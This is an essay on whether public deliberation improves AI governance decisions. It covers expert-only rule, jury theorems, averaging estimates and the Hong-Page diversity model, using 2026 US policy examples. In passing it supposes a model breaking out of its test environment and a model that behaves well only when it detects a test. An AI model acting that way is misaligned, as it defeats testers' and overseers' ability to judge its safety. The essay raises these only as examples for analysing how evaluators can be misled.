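# Does Public Deliberation Improve Decisions About AI? Epistemic Arguments Against Expert-Only Governance

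## What the argument claims and what it opposes

Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is justified partly because it tends to reach correct or good decisions. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) Its defenders hold that a large and varied public has relevant knowledge that a small group lacks, even when the group's members are very able. Applied to the governance of artificial intelligence, the view opposes the familiar proposal that a few experts should decide what to do about AI because it moves too fast and matters too much for public debate.

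One example of the decisions in question is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary safety commitments that six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. In December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed deadlines, including one for hiring an outside auditor by the end of the year. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the parties to that meeting were the companies and government officials.

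### The urgency argument

The case for leaving the public out of such decisions has three premises:

1. The stakes of AI are extreme.
2. There is little time in which to act.
3. The public is too slow, or too uninformed, to help.

From these it is supposed to follow that a small group of experts should decide.

The premises about stakes and time have some support. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, one of the companies that signed the accord, warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the government's task force has 120 days from 15 October 2026, or until mid-February 2027, to work out how Washington should handle AI. This deadline shows how much time officials have allowed, which is weaker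 evidence than it may seem of how much time there is. Epistemic democrats can grant that the stakes are high and the time short, but they dispute the claim about the public.

That claim combines two complaints, that the public is ignorant and that it is slow, which need different answers. The epistemic reply mostly addresses the first. The political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) does not require each citizen to know a great deal. On her account, a group's intelligence depends on each member's ability and on the group's cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how its members represent a problem and search for solutions. Including more people tends to add diversity. But she says that more people make a group smarter when other things are equal, and those other things include the burdens of communication. Time is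 surely one of those burdens, so answering the charge of slowness requires evidence about how quickly citizens can deliberate and how much harm a delay does.

The argument also has a gap. Even if the public is slow and badly informed, that is a reason to let experts decide only if they would do better, and the premises do not establish that. The extreme stakes do not establish it either, since they make mistakes more harmful no matter who makes them.

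### Technocracy, epistocracy and the shortcut

Writers on expert rule use several terms for it, sometimes in different senses. Here, technocracy means decision-making by people who hold their positions for their technical expertise and do not answer directly to the public. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview of the field, defines it more loosely as decision-making led by experts. The philosopher Lisa Herzog includes a judgment in her definition, that technocracy gives unelected experts decisions that the people's representatives should make. It seems better to leave that judgment out, because the dispute is about whether experts should make a given decision.

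Epistocracy gives more political power to those who know more. It might, for instance, restrict the vote to people who pass a test of political knowledge, which would abandon one person, one vote. A technocracy can keep that principle while moving important decisions away from voters. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, extend the word "epistocracy" to the narrower practice of consulting experts in ethics, or ethical theories, to determine which constraints an AI system should obey.

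Most people who would leave the public out of an AI decision want a technocratic shortcut, which means excluding the public from a decision it would otherwise share in, on the ground that experts decide faster or better. They need not want either of these forms of government, and a convinced democrat can favour the shortcut for one decision and oppose it for the next. The shortcut usually removes deliberation, which is discussion in which participants exchange reasons and may change their minds before a decision.

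### Better decisions and the right to a say

People who object to expert rule may mean that it produces worse decisions, or that it wrongs those it excludes. Steingrüber and Baum call these instrumental and non-instrumental reasons, and their examples show how easily the two can be confused. If experts chose an AI system's values and the system then neglected some group of users, that would be a bad result that one could in principle measure. But imposing the experts' values on everyone might still be wrong even if the results were excellent.

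The two claims are independent. Someone may think that citizens have a right to share even in decisions they make badly, while someone who denies that right may still favour wide participation because it improves decisions. Herzog rests her case for democracy on the equal moral status of citizens, and adds that she sees no reason to think real democracies handle knowledge so badly. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, recall that early deliberative democrats mostly cared about the respect and equality that people express by hearing everyone out. *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* describes a later "epistemic turn", after which the main question became whether there are epistemic reasons to decide by deliberation.

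The claim that public deliberation improves decisions answers the urgency argument better than an appeal to citizens' rights does. Someone who wants to leave urgent decisions to experts can concede that citizens have a right to a say and reply that emergencies override rights. If wider participation also improves the decision, excluding the public sacrifices fairness for no benefit. But the claim about quality is easier to challenge because it is partly empirical. If experts turn out to do better on some class of questions, the claim gives no reason to involve the public in those.

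Steingrüber and Baum distinguish two ways in which public participation might produce better results. People may know better than any expert what is good for them, or large groups may be better at finding correct answers on any subject. They also warn epistemic democrats that pointing to experts' biases becomes an argument only if one estimates how large the risk is and shows that the democratic alternative does not run it too.

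### From Aristotle to Landemore

The idea that many heads are better than a few is old. Aristotle compared the judgement of a crowd to a feast to which many contribute, which can be better than a dinner provided at one person's expense. It is unclear how much he meant by this, since the comparison would also favour a council of nobles over a king. Condorcet gave the idea a mathematical form in 1785. Under his jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. John Stuart Mill defended representative government in 1861 and, as Landemore notes, considered bureaucracy a more serious rival to it than monarchy or aristocracy. He wanted assemblies to choose the experts who would make the laws. John Dewey divided the work differently in 1927, arguing that the wearer of a shoe knows best where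 it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. In this century, David Estlund has argued that democracy does better than chance at reaching right decisions, and Landemore has argued that it does better than any form of rule by the few.

Estlund's comparison explains why one might prefer a vote to a coin toss, even though a coin toss is perfectly fair. But a procedure can do better than a coin toss and still do much worse than a panel of specialists, so better-than-chance voting is not enough to answer the urgency argument. Answering it requires something like Landemore's stronger claim, at least for the decisions in question.

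### The many and the few, with the same advisers

The stronger claim compares democracy with oligarchy, where each has competent experts at its service. Landemore clarifies this in a passage from her 2013 book, which Moore (2020) quotes in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*. The claim sounds absurd if it is read as comparing citizens with engineers, since nobody thinks that a crowd knows more about neural networks than the engineers who build them. But that reading compares people who might decide with people who might advise.

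The American task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, commissioned a report on the risks of AI from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. A legislature could commission the same report, and so could a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by stratified lottery that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Someone who objects that most citizens cannot judge whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build has shown only that citizens need advisers, as the task force evidently does too.

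If the advisers made the decision themselves, as a defender of expert-only governance may propose, they would be a small group deciding for everyone else. The defender would then have to show that the advisers' technical knowledge also makes them better at weighing everything else the decision involves.

Moore quotes this clarification as an example of what is going wrong. Sceptics about democracy have been accused of arguing with "straw guardians", because they write as though the only alternative to granting the public its every wish were deference to a select group. Moore finds the same fault in epistemic democrats, who argue against an imagined regime of pure expert rule. By assuming that both sides have the same experts, they leave out how experts work inside a democracy, who scrutinises them, and how a layperson is to judge what they say.

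For AI this criticism seems largely right. If machine-learning researchers can make better use of a technical report than citizens can, giving the report to a panel of each does not make the panels equal, and Landemore's comparison leaves out part of the difficulty. Moore himself thinks the difficulty is manageable, because laypeople can question an expert's reasoning without being able to reproduce it. They can acquire what he calls, after the sociologists Collins and Evans, interactional expertise, which is the ability to speak the language of a specialism without being able to practise it. He admits that acquiring it is demanding.

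Most arrangements that people propose mix rule by the few with rule by the many. When AI executives offered G7 leaders a common framework for setting standards in 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer and adding government and civil society to the process. Elected government is also a mixture. *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* defends it as a special form of epistocracy, arguing that a well-designed system can produce an especially competent group to govern. A parliament is a small group, so if Landemore's comparison is to count parliaments as rule by the many, that term has to include rule by a few whom the many choose and can dismiss.

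### What would make a decision correct

Claiming that one procedure makes better decisions than another requires a standard for "better" that does not depend on the procedure. Landemore accepts this requirement for any epistemic account of democracy. In a criminal trial, for example, whether the defendant committed the crime does not depend on the verdict, so a verdict can be mistaken and one kind of jury can be more reliable than another. If the right decision were whatever a fair vote produced, voters could never be wrong, and it would make no sense to ask whether experts would have done better.

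One can test a decision procedure on questions whose answers become known later, and then trust it, with some caution, on similar questions whose answers are still unknown. This weakens the critics' objection that if somebody can tell which decision is correct, we should follow that person instead of voting, and if nobody can tell, nobody can show that votes tend to be right. How much such testing helps depends on the kind of question, and AI policy involves at least three kinds.

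Some questions are factual, such as whether a model will break out of its test environment if someone gives it a certain task. These questions have a clear standard of correctness, because an experiment or later events will eventually settle them. They are also where specialist knowledge is most obviously useful.

Other questions are evaluative, such as whether a risk is worth taking, and experiments cannot answer them. Steingrüber and Baum point out that people are uncertain what the right values are and whether there is a single right answer. A common reason for consulting the public about the values of AI systems is that nobody knows which values are correct, but epistemic democrats will find it hard to say this and also claim that the public is good at finding the correct ones. A more modest standard may avoid the problem. If a good decision is one that serves the people it affects, then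 whether a decision is good depends on facts about their lives, and they know many of those facts. Even so, as Steingrüber and Baum say, one would have to deal with cases in which people seem to vote against their own interests.

Most policy questions mix facts and values. For example, which rule a government should adopt for testing new AI models depends on what the tests can detect, a factual matter, and on how much undetected danger is tolerable, a value judgment. The technocratic shortcut is easiest to take unnoticed in mixed questions like this, because expertise about the facts can pass for expertise about the whole question. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, companies that follow certain technical standards are presumed to comply with the law. Unver finds in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that industry and technical experts dominate the bodies that write those standards.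 Those bodies make most of the choices about acceptable risk and trade-offs in fairness, treating them as engineering questions.

The White House accord leaves similar choices with the companies. Each is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company's engineers may well be the best judges of whether a control works, but the people who would bear the consequences might reasonably expect to be heard on how often it can be allowed to fail before the company must stop using the model.

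Steingrüber and Baum find a related confusion in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers can instill values in a model by training it on human ratings of its answers or on a written list of principles. These methods work equally well whether a philosopher or the public has chosen the values, but some authors discuss them as though they settled which values a model should have.

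The factual and evaluative parts of a mixed question are harder to separate than these examples may suggest. Moore notes that anyone who defers to an expert takes on what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the risk of acting on a claim that turns out false. Someone who accepts an engineer's word that a model is safe is judging that the harm of wrongly trusting the model is tolerable compared with the harm of wrongly holding it back. Values can therefore influence an apparently factual finding by affecting how much evidence someone demands before accepting it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have raised a related concern about research on existential risk.

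## Majority votes and averaged estimates

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns the probability that the answer a group chooses by majority vote is correct. It applies most directly to factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether a new model will break out of its test environment.

### The jury theorem

Suppose that *n* people vote, where *n* is odd so that there are no ties, and that each has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct answer. Suppose also that their votes are independent, so that learning that some voters were right would not change the probability that the others were. The probability of a correct majority is then

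$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. When *p* is greater than one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

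The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. As the number of votes grows, the share that are correct settles close to *p*, so if *p* is above one half, the majority is almost certainly right. Even a tiny bias is enough when there are many voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that a majority vote among 100,000 people who are each right only 51% of the time would be correct with probability of about 0.99999999987.

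A larger group can therefore make up for its members' lower ability. A majority of 11 experts who are each right 70% of the time is right about 92% of the time. If ordinary voters are each right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 of them is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. The voters' majority becomes more accurate than the experts' at about 200 voters. Alexander Hamilton defended the Electoral College, which formally elects American presidents, by arguing that a small, well-informed group would choose better than the general public. *Epistemic aspects of representative government* (Goodin and Spiekermann, 2012) uses the jury theorem to challenge that claim.

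The result also holds for more than two options. Christian List and Robert Goodin have shown that when the option with the most votes wins, each voter need only be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. With four options, voters who each have a 28% chance of picking the correct one and a 24% chance of picking each wrong one will almost certainly choose correctly as a group if there are enough of them.

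Jury theorems also assume that people vote for what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a member of a nine-person jury who thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the others split four to four, but in that case four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, which is a reason to acquit. If every juror reasoned this way, they would acquit someone they all thought was guilty. In a large electorate, the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight wish to vote sincerely outweighs this reasoning, so the problem is probably more serious for a panel of experts than for the public.

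### Voters who do worse than chance

If *p* is below one half, the theorem implies that a majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and that its chances fall as the group grows. When voters are each right 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is right less than 0.1% of the time.

Robert Goodin and David Estlund observe that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, the voters' average competence is probably close to either 0.6 or 0.4. We cannot tell which from the vote alone, so we need some other reason to think that the majority is right.

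Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is if we have no evidence about voters' competence. He models this ignorance by drawing each voter's probability of being right independently from a distribution centred on one half. He proves that the majority's probability of being right almost surely does not approach one as the electorate grows, because the good voters' advantage over the bad ones is never large enough to outweigh the random variation in votes. Tilting the distribution slightly towards competence restores the conclusion, while tilting it slightly the other way makes the majority of a very large electorate almost surely wrong.

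The result depends heavily on drawing each voter's competence separately. If all voters had the same unknown competence, and every value between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the theorem's conclusion would hold half the time. But Romaniega Sancho seems right to place the burden of proof on those who invoke the theorem. For a question about AI, they need evidence that the voters would do better than chance on questions of that kind.

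### Errors that voters share

A secret ballot does not make votes independent, because people who never speak to one another can make the same mistake after reading the same thing. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent, and prevents them from communicating. Most reasonable economists will be wrong if the public data make the banks look healthier than they are, or if they all interpret good data with the same bad theory.

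A simple model shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose half the time everyone follows a single source, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise people vote independently as before. The majority is then right with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × *P<sub>n</sub>*. Since *P<sub>n</sub>* cannot exceed 1, the group's accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many people vote.

| Group size | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 55% | Each right 45% | Each right 55%, but following the shared source half the time |
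|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 45% | 58% |
| 11 | 92% | 63% | 37% | 62% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84% | 16% | 72% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | under 0.1% | just under 80% |

In this model, no crowd can match 11 independent experts. But the experts may also share a source. If they follow it half the time, their accuracy falls from 92% to 76%, and the public again overtakes them at about 200 voters, although its lead never exceeds four percentage points however many people vote.

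This is a problem for Landemore's comparison, in which the many and the few have the same advisers. If 1,001 citizens all take their view of a model's dangers from one official report, their majority can improve on that report only to the extent that some of them know something it omits or they interpret it differently.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann try to make the theorem apply more widely by reinterpreting independence and competence. Votes with a common cause may be independent once we hold that cause fixed. For example, if everyone has read the same report, then given what it says, one reader's mistake may not change the chance that another reader makes it. We can hold fixed the available evidence, an opinion leader's interpretation of it, or all the common causes at once. If voters respond competently to shared evidence,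 a large group will tend to reach the verdict that the evidence best supports, which will be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

Holding the circumstances fixed restores independence but makes competence harder to defend, because we then have to ask how competent voters are in those circumstances. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half of all problems are easy and half are difficult. Each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% of the time on the difficult ones, for an average of 74%. The majority in a large group gets nearly every easy problem right, but it does worse than a single voter on the difficult ones. It is right on about 26% of them with 1,001 voters and about 2% with 10,001. Its overall accuracy therefore falls towards 50% as the group grows, below the single voter's 74%.

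To exclude such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann require easy problems to be at least as common as equally difficult ones, meaning that for any amount *e*, a competence of 0.5 + *e* must be at least as common as a competence of 0.5 − *e*. The example violates this because a competence of 0.49 is common and a competence of 0.51 never occurs. They prove that under this condition larger groups are more reliable, but their reliability approaches a limit equal to the share of easy problems plus half the share of exactly neutral ones. If 80% of the problems are easy and the rest difficult, the limit is 0.8.

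This seems a much more sensible measure of the value of numbers than Condorcet's, since nobody believes that a nation of voters is infallible. It also changes the comparison with experts, because the same problem may be easy for engineers and difficult for the public, or the reverse. A problem is easy for a group, in this sense, if the evidence leads its members towards the truth more often than not. If 90% of some class of problems are easy for experts and 80% are easy for citizens, a large enough panel of experts will be right more often than any number of citizens.

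Some problems are difficult for nearly everyone because the truth is very specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a climate panel asked whether temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Members who always answer no will usually be right, but they will all be wrong in the one case where the answer is yes. Warnings about AI can be similarly specific, such as a warning that a certain model will help someone carry out a certain kind of attack. A group that dismisses every such warning could have an excellent record and still miss a serious threat.

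### Experts can vote too

Steingrüber and Baum point out that defenders of expert rule can also use the jury theorem, by letting only experts vote. The theorem does not favour ordinary citizens. A majority of 101 experts who are each right 70% of the time is right more than 99.99% of the time, and matching it would take well over a thousand voters who are each right 55% of the time. At those sizes, both groups are so reliable that it hardly matters which one decides. If the original assumptions held, we could choose between a large expert panel and a large public based on cost or fairness. Decision quality becomes a serious reason to prefer one of them only when the assumptions fail, and then the choice depends on which group's members more often make the same errors.

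Adding less able members can make a good panel worse. Romaniega Sancho discusses five voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. One of the best two deciding alone is right 90% of the time, but a simple majority of all five is right only 87.7% of the time. If the best two each get three times the voting weight of each other voter, accuracy rises to 92.7%. The weaker voters then affect the result only when the best two disagree, by breaking the tie.

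The same thing happens in the larger example when the 11 experts and 101 of the 55% voters all vote independently. With one vote each, the combined group is right about 92% of the time (if a coin toss settles ties), no better than the experts alone. If each expert has four votes, the group is right about 96% of the time. Leaving the public out would therefore throw away useful information, even though each member of the public is much less reliable than each expert.

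This only partly helps the case for epistemic democracy, since a system that gives experts four votes each is an epistocracy. Romaniega Sancho defends a version in which everyone keeps at least one vote and the extra weight tracks competence imperfectly. He proves that such weights can make the theorem hold under almost any evidence about how competent voters are. Someone would still have to measure competence, though, and obvious proxies such as a university degree may be poor indicators of who can judge a question about AI.

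### Averaging estimates

Many questions about AI call for a number, such as the probability of a serious accident or the year in which systems will reach some level of ability. A group can answer these by averaging its members' estimates. If the estimates are *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>n</sub>*, their average is *c* and the true value is θ, then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

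The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page call this the diversity prediction theorem and call the variance the group's diversity.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 4, 10 and 19. Their average guess is 11, so its squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 36, 0 and 81, which average 39. The squared distances from 11 are 49, 1 and 64, which average 38. This second average is the variance of the guesses, and subtracting it from the average individual squared error always gives the squared error of the average guess, here 39 − 38 = 1. Since variance is never negative, the average guess never has a larger squared error than the individuals have on average. It can still be less accurate than the best individual guess, which in this example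 was exactly right.

Landemore likes this account partly because it does not need a huge electorate. Three people are enough if they tend to err in different directions. She expects this when they attend to different things, such as when one voter judges a presidential candidate on social policy and another on economic policy. She concedes that if citizens share a prejudice, a majority vote can be worse than the judgement of a randomly chosen citizen. But she thinks the worst case is implausible, because it requires people who are both very inaccurate and very alike, and a free society encourages dissent.

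In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) objects that the equation is an identity, true of any set of numbers, and does not show that adding diversity reduces error. (The paper mainly criticizes a different theorem by Hong and Page, about groups that solve problems.) The average error and the variance both depend on the same estimates, so increasing the variance may also change the average error. In his example, the variance more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.14, but the squared error of the average becomes more than forty times larger.

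In the example of the three guesses, too, the effect of more diversity depends on whether it offsets the group's existing error or adds to it. If the person who guessed 19 had guessed 28, the variance would have risen from 38 to 104. But the average squared error would have risen from 39 to 120, and the group's squared error from 1 to 16. If instead the person who guessed 4 had guessed 1, the variance would have risen to 54, and the group's average would have been exactly right.

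Romaniega's objection is correct, and Page himself has written that choosing the most diverse group would make even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals. It still follows from the identity that if the members of two groups are equally accurate on average, the group whose members disagree more has the more accurate average estimate. But the identity can't be used to show that a more inclusive group will be better, because including more people may change both the members' average accuracy and how much they disagree.

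Whether a larger group helps depends on how its members' errors are correlated. If no direction of error is more likely than another, each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, then the expected squared error of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

As *n* grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays the same. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million people do no better than ten independent people of the same ability. If everyone is also biased in the same direction, as they might be after hearing the same exaggerated claim, the square of that shared bias adds to the error, and averaging can't remove it.

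### Who shares errors about AI

Members of the public share sources of error about AI, and so do experts. Most people have no direct evidence of what an unreleased model can do. They depend on news reports, which often depend on what the company has announced, so a misleading announcement could cause millions of people to make the same mistake. A large poll on such questions may provide little more information than a small one.

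AI researchers have better evidence, but many of them studied the same subjects, use the same tests and work for a handful of companies. If a standard safety test fails to detect some danger, the researchers who rely on it will all miss it, as the economists did in 2007. Their employers may also give them similar reasons to be optimistic. These similarities don't show that experts' errors are more correlated than the public's. Testing that would require putting the same questions to both groups and comparing their errors once the answers were known. Even a group with highly correlated errors may be more accurate if its members are much more able.

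Collecting new evidence reduces correlation better than collecting more opinions about the old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes doctors who each run their own test on the same patient, so that every additional doctor contributes information. People who each try their own way of making an AI model misbehave can also contribute new information. Something about the patient might still spoil every test, and a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would mislead every tester. Reports from people who use the model in their ordinary work might reveal the problem, because they are not running tests.

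One such outsider could improve a group's average estimate more than several additional experts would. For example, if the errors of 11 experts have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as accurate as that of 1.8 independent experts. Adding ten more experts of the same kind would raise this only to 1.9. Adding one outsider whose errors are independent of theirs would raise it to about 2.1, even if the outsider's error variance were twice an expert's and the group weighted all estimates equally. However, a specialist from another field would help just as much as an ordinary citizen if the specialist's errors were equally independent.

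## How diverse problem solvers can beat the best ones

Votes and averages combine answers that people already have. But nobody starts with a good answer to some questions about AI, such as how to write a rule that makes companies report serious accidents without flooding the regulator with trivial ones. Group members can then improve on each other's proposals. Hong and Page (2004) modelled groups that work this way in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They found that a randomly selected group of capable problem solvers can do better than a group of the individually best ones, and summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". Landemore's case for democracy relies heavily on their result.

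They meant cognitive diversity and warned that demographically diverse groups often have more conflict and more trouble communicating. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* also warns against unjustified inferences from one kind of diversity to another. A citizens' assembly that matches the population in age and sex has the relevant kind only if people of different ages and sexes tend to approach the problem differently.

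### Taking turns on a ring

In the model, possible solutions are positions on a ring, and each position has a value that measures how good the solution is. The problem solvers, which Hong and Page call agents, look for the highest value. Each agent has its own short list of step sizes. It tries the first step on its list and moves only if the new position has a higher value. It then tries the next step from its current position, returning to the start of the list after the last one, and stops when none of its steps would reach a higher value.

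Suppose the ring has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, with values 10, 20, 15, 12, 30, 5, 25 and 40, and the search starts at position 0. Agent A has steps 1 and 2. It moves to position 1, worth 20, and gets stuck there because positions 2 and 3 are worth 15 and 12. Agent B has steps 3 and 5. It moves to position 3, worth 12, and then to position 6, worth 25. From there its steps lead around the ring to positions 1 and 3, which are worth less, so it gets stuck too.

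In a group, the agents take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none can find a higher value. If A goes first, it gets stuck at position 1. B can then step to position 4, worth 30, and on to position 7, worth 40, the highest value on the ring. If B goes first, it gets stuck at position 6, and A reaches position 7 in one step. Two copies of A would stop at a value of 20 and two copies of B at 25, because a copy gets stuck where the original does.

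This shows that diversity helps, but not that it can beat ability. To show that it can, we can add an agent C with steps 2 and 3 and compare the values the agents reach from every starting position.

| Start (value) | A alone | B alone | C alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (10) | 20 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 (20) | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 (15) | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 (12) | 30 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
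| 4 (30) | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 (5) | 40 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 (25) | 40 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| 7 (40) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 31.25 | 32.5 | 36.25 | 40 |

C is the best agent and B the second best, but both get stuck at position 6, so B cannot help C there. Even if C goes first, they average only 36.25, the same as C alone. A and B are the two weakest agents, yet together they always reach 40, because position 7 is the only one where both get stuck. A pair drawn at random from the three averages 38.75 (if C goes before B when those two are drawn), which is better than the two best agents do together.

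Individual scores do not show where an agent gets stuck, or whether others in the group get stuck there too. Hong and Page conclude that a person's value to a group depends on who else is in it, and that how differently someone thinks may matter more than how well they do alone.

### The simulation

Hong and Page used a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every agent had three different step sizes, chosen from 1 to 12 in one version and from 1 to 20 in another. Since the order of the steps matters, there were 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents in the first version and 6,840 in the second. Hong and Page scored each agent by the average value it reached from all starting positions. They then compared a group of the highest scorers with a random group of the same size. These are their averages over 50 trials:

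| Groups compared | Score of best agents | Score of random agents | Diversity of best agents | Diversity of random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

Diversity here is the percentage of places at which two agents' lists differ, averaged over all pairs in the group. The best agents are less diverse because they tend to share the steps that work well on a particular ring. Hong and Page found similar results with rings of 200 to 10,000 positions and lists of two to seven steps.

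The random groups won by only one to three points, and the agents differed very little in ability. In one run with steps up to 12, the best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. A group chosen at random gives up little ability when the worst candidate is nearly as good as the best. Engineers and the general public presumably differ much more in their ability to find a flaw in a safety test. The best agents are also hardly experts in the usual sense, because the values are random and doing well on one ring does not make an agent likely to do well on the next. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that such models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability.

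### The theorem and its conditions

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. Let *X* be a finite set of solutions, and let *V*(*x*) be the value of solution *x*, scaled so that the single best solution, *x*\*, has value 1. A function φ describes each agent, where φ(*x*) is the solution at which the agent stops if it starts at *x*. The theorem has four explicit conditions:

1. No agent ever makes a solution worse, and no agent can improve on its own stopping point. In symbols, *V*(φ(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*) and φ(φ(*x*)) = φ(*x*).
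2. The problem is difficult, meaning that no agent finds *x*\* from every starting point.
3. The agents are diverse, meaning that for every solution other than *x*\*, at least one agent moves away from it.
4. One agent has a higher average score than any other.

Hong and Page also assume that a group stops only when no member can improve on its current solution. They draw agents at random from a pool in which every agent has some chance of being picked, and the same agent can be picked more than once. They prove that, with probability one, there are a number *N*<sub>1</sub> and a larger number *N* such that *N*<sub>1</sub> agents drawn at random do better as a group than the best *N*<sub>1</sub> of *N* agents drawn at random.

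The proof has two parts. Let *m* be the probability of drawing the agent that is least likely to come up. The chance that *n* random agents are all stuck at a given solution other than *x*\* is then at most (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding this up over all such solutions gives

$$P(\text{the group can get stuck short of } x^*) \le (|X|-1)(1-m)^n$$

which approaches zero as *n* grows, so a large enough random group will find the best solution. Meanwhile, if *N* is much larger than *N*<sub>1</sub>, the *N* draws will include at least *N*<sub>1</sub> copies of the best agent. The group of the best then consists entirely of copies of one agent. They do no better together than that agent does alone, and the second condition ensures that it sometimes fails.

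Agents A, B and C satisfy all these conditions. If we draw ten times from the three, each equally likely, the group has a 98% chance of including A and at least one of the others. Such a group always reaches 40. The best ten of 100 draws will almost certainly be ten copies of C, which average 36.25.

### Is it trivial, and is it diversity?

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because Hong and Page allow two solutions to have the same value. One agent can then move the group from the first solution to the second and another agent can move it back, so the diversity condition holds even though neither agent improves the solution. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this.

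The charge of triviality is harder to answer. The theorem's conditions imply that the whole pool working together always finds the best solution, that the best agent alone does not, and that copies of the best agent add nothing. It follows almost immediately that the whole pool beats a group of copies. In Thompson's example with six agents, the theorem would compare fifty agents drawn with repeats from the six with the best fifty of 10,000 drawn the same way, which is not how any employer chooses staff.

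Romaniega adds that real people who think alike can still divide up the work. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Jason Brennan, in which a magic wand creates people to solve a very hard problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, ninety-nine of a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would be useless. Without copies, the theorem no longer guarantees that the random group beats the best group, because the best group may then include everyone the random group needs. The guarantee also fails if two agents tie for best and each can continue where the other gets stuck.

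These objections seem right about the theorem. Page has written that it is true just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true, but this certainty covers only the step from the conditions to the conclusion, not how often real groups meet the conditions. Still, diversity can beat ability even when no group contains copies of the same agent. A, B and C are all different, and A and B outperform B and C. Hong and Page's simulation also compared groups of distinct agents. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws a suitably modest lesson from their results. The fastest runners make the best relay team, but it is not a conceptual truth that the best individuals make the best team for every task.

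The simulation has to be judged separately from the theorem because, as Thompson points out, it does not generally meet the theorem's conditions. If the largest step is 12, every agent stops at any position worth more than each of the next twelve. About one position in thirteen meets this description, or roughly 150 on a ring of 2,000, but the theorem allows only one.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributes it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve an algorithm. She argues that if diversity were the cause, the most diverse possible groups should do even better than random ones, but in her tests they did worse than the median random group.

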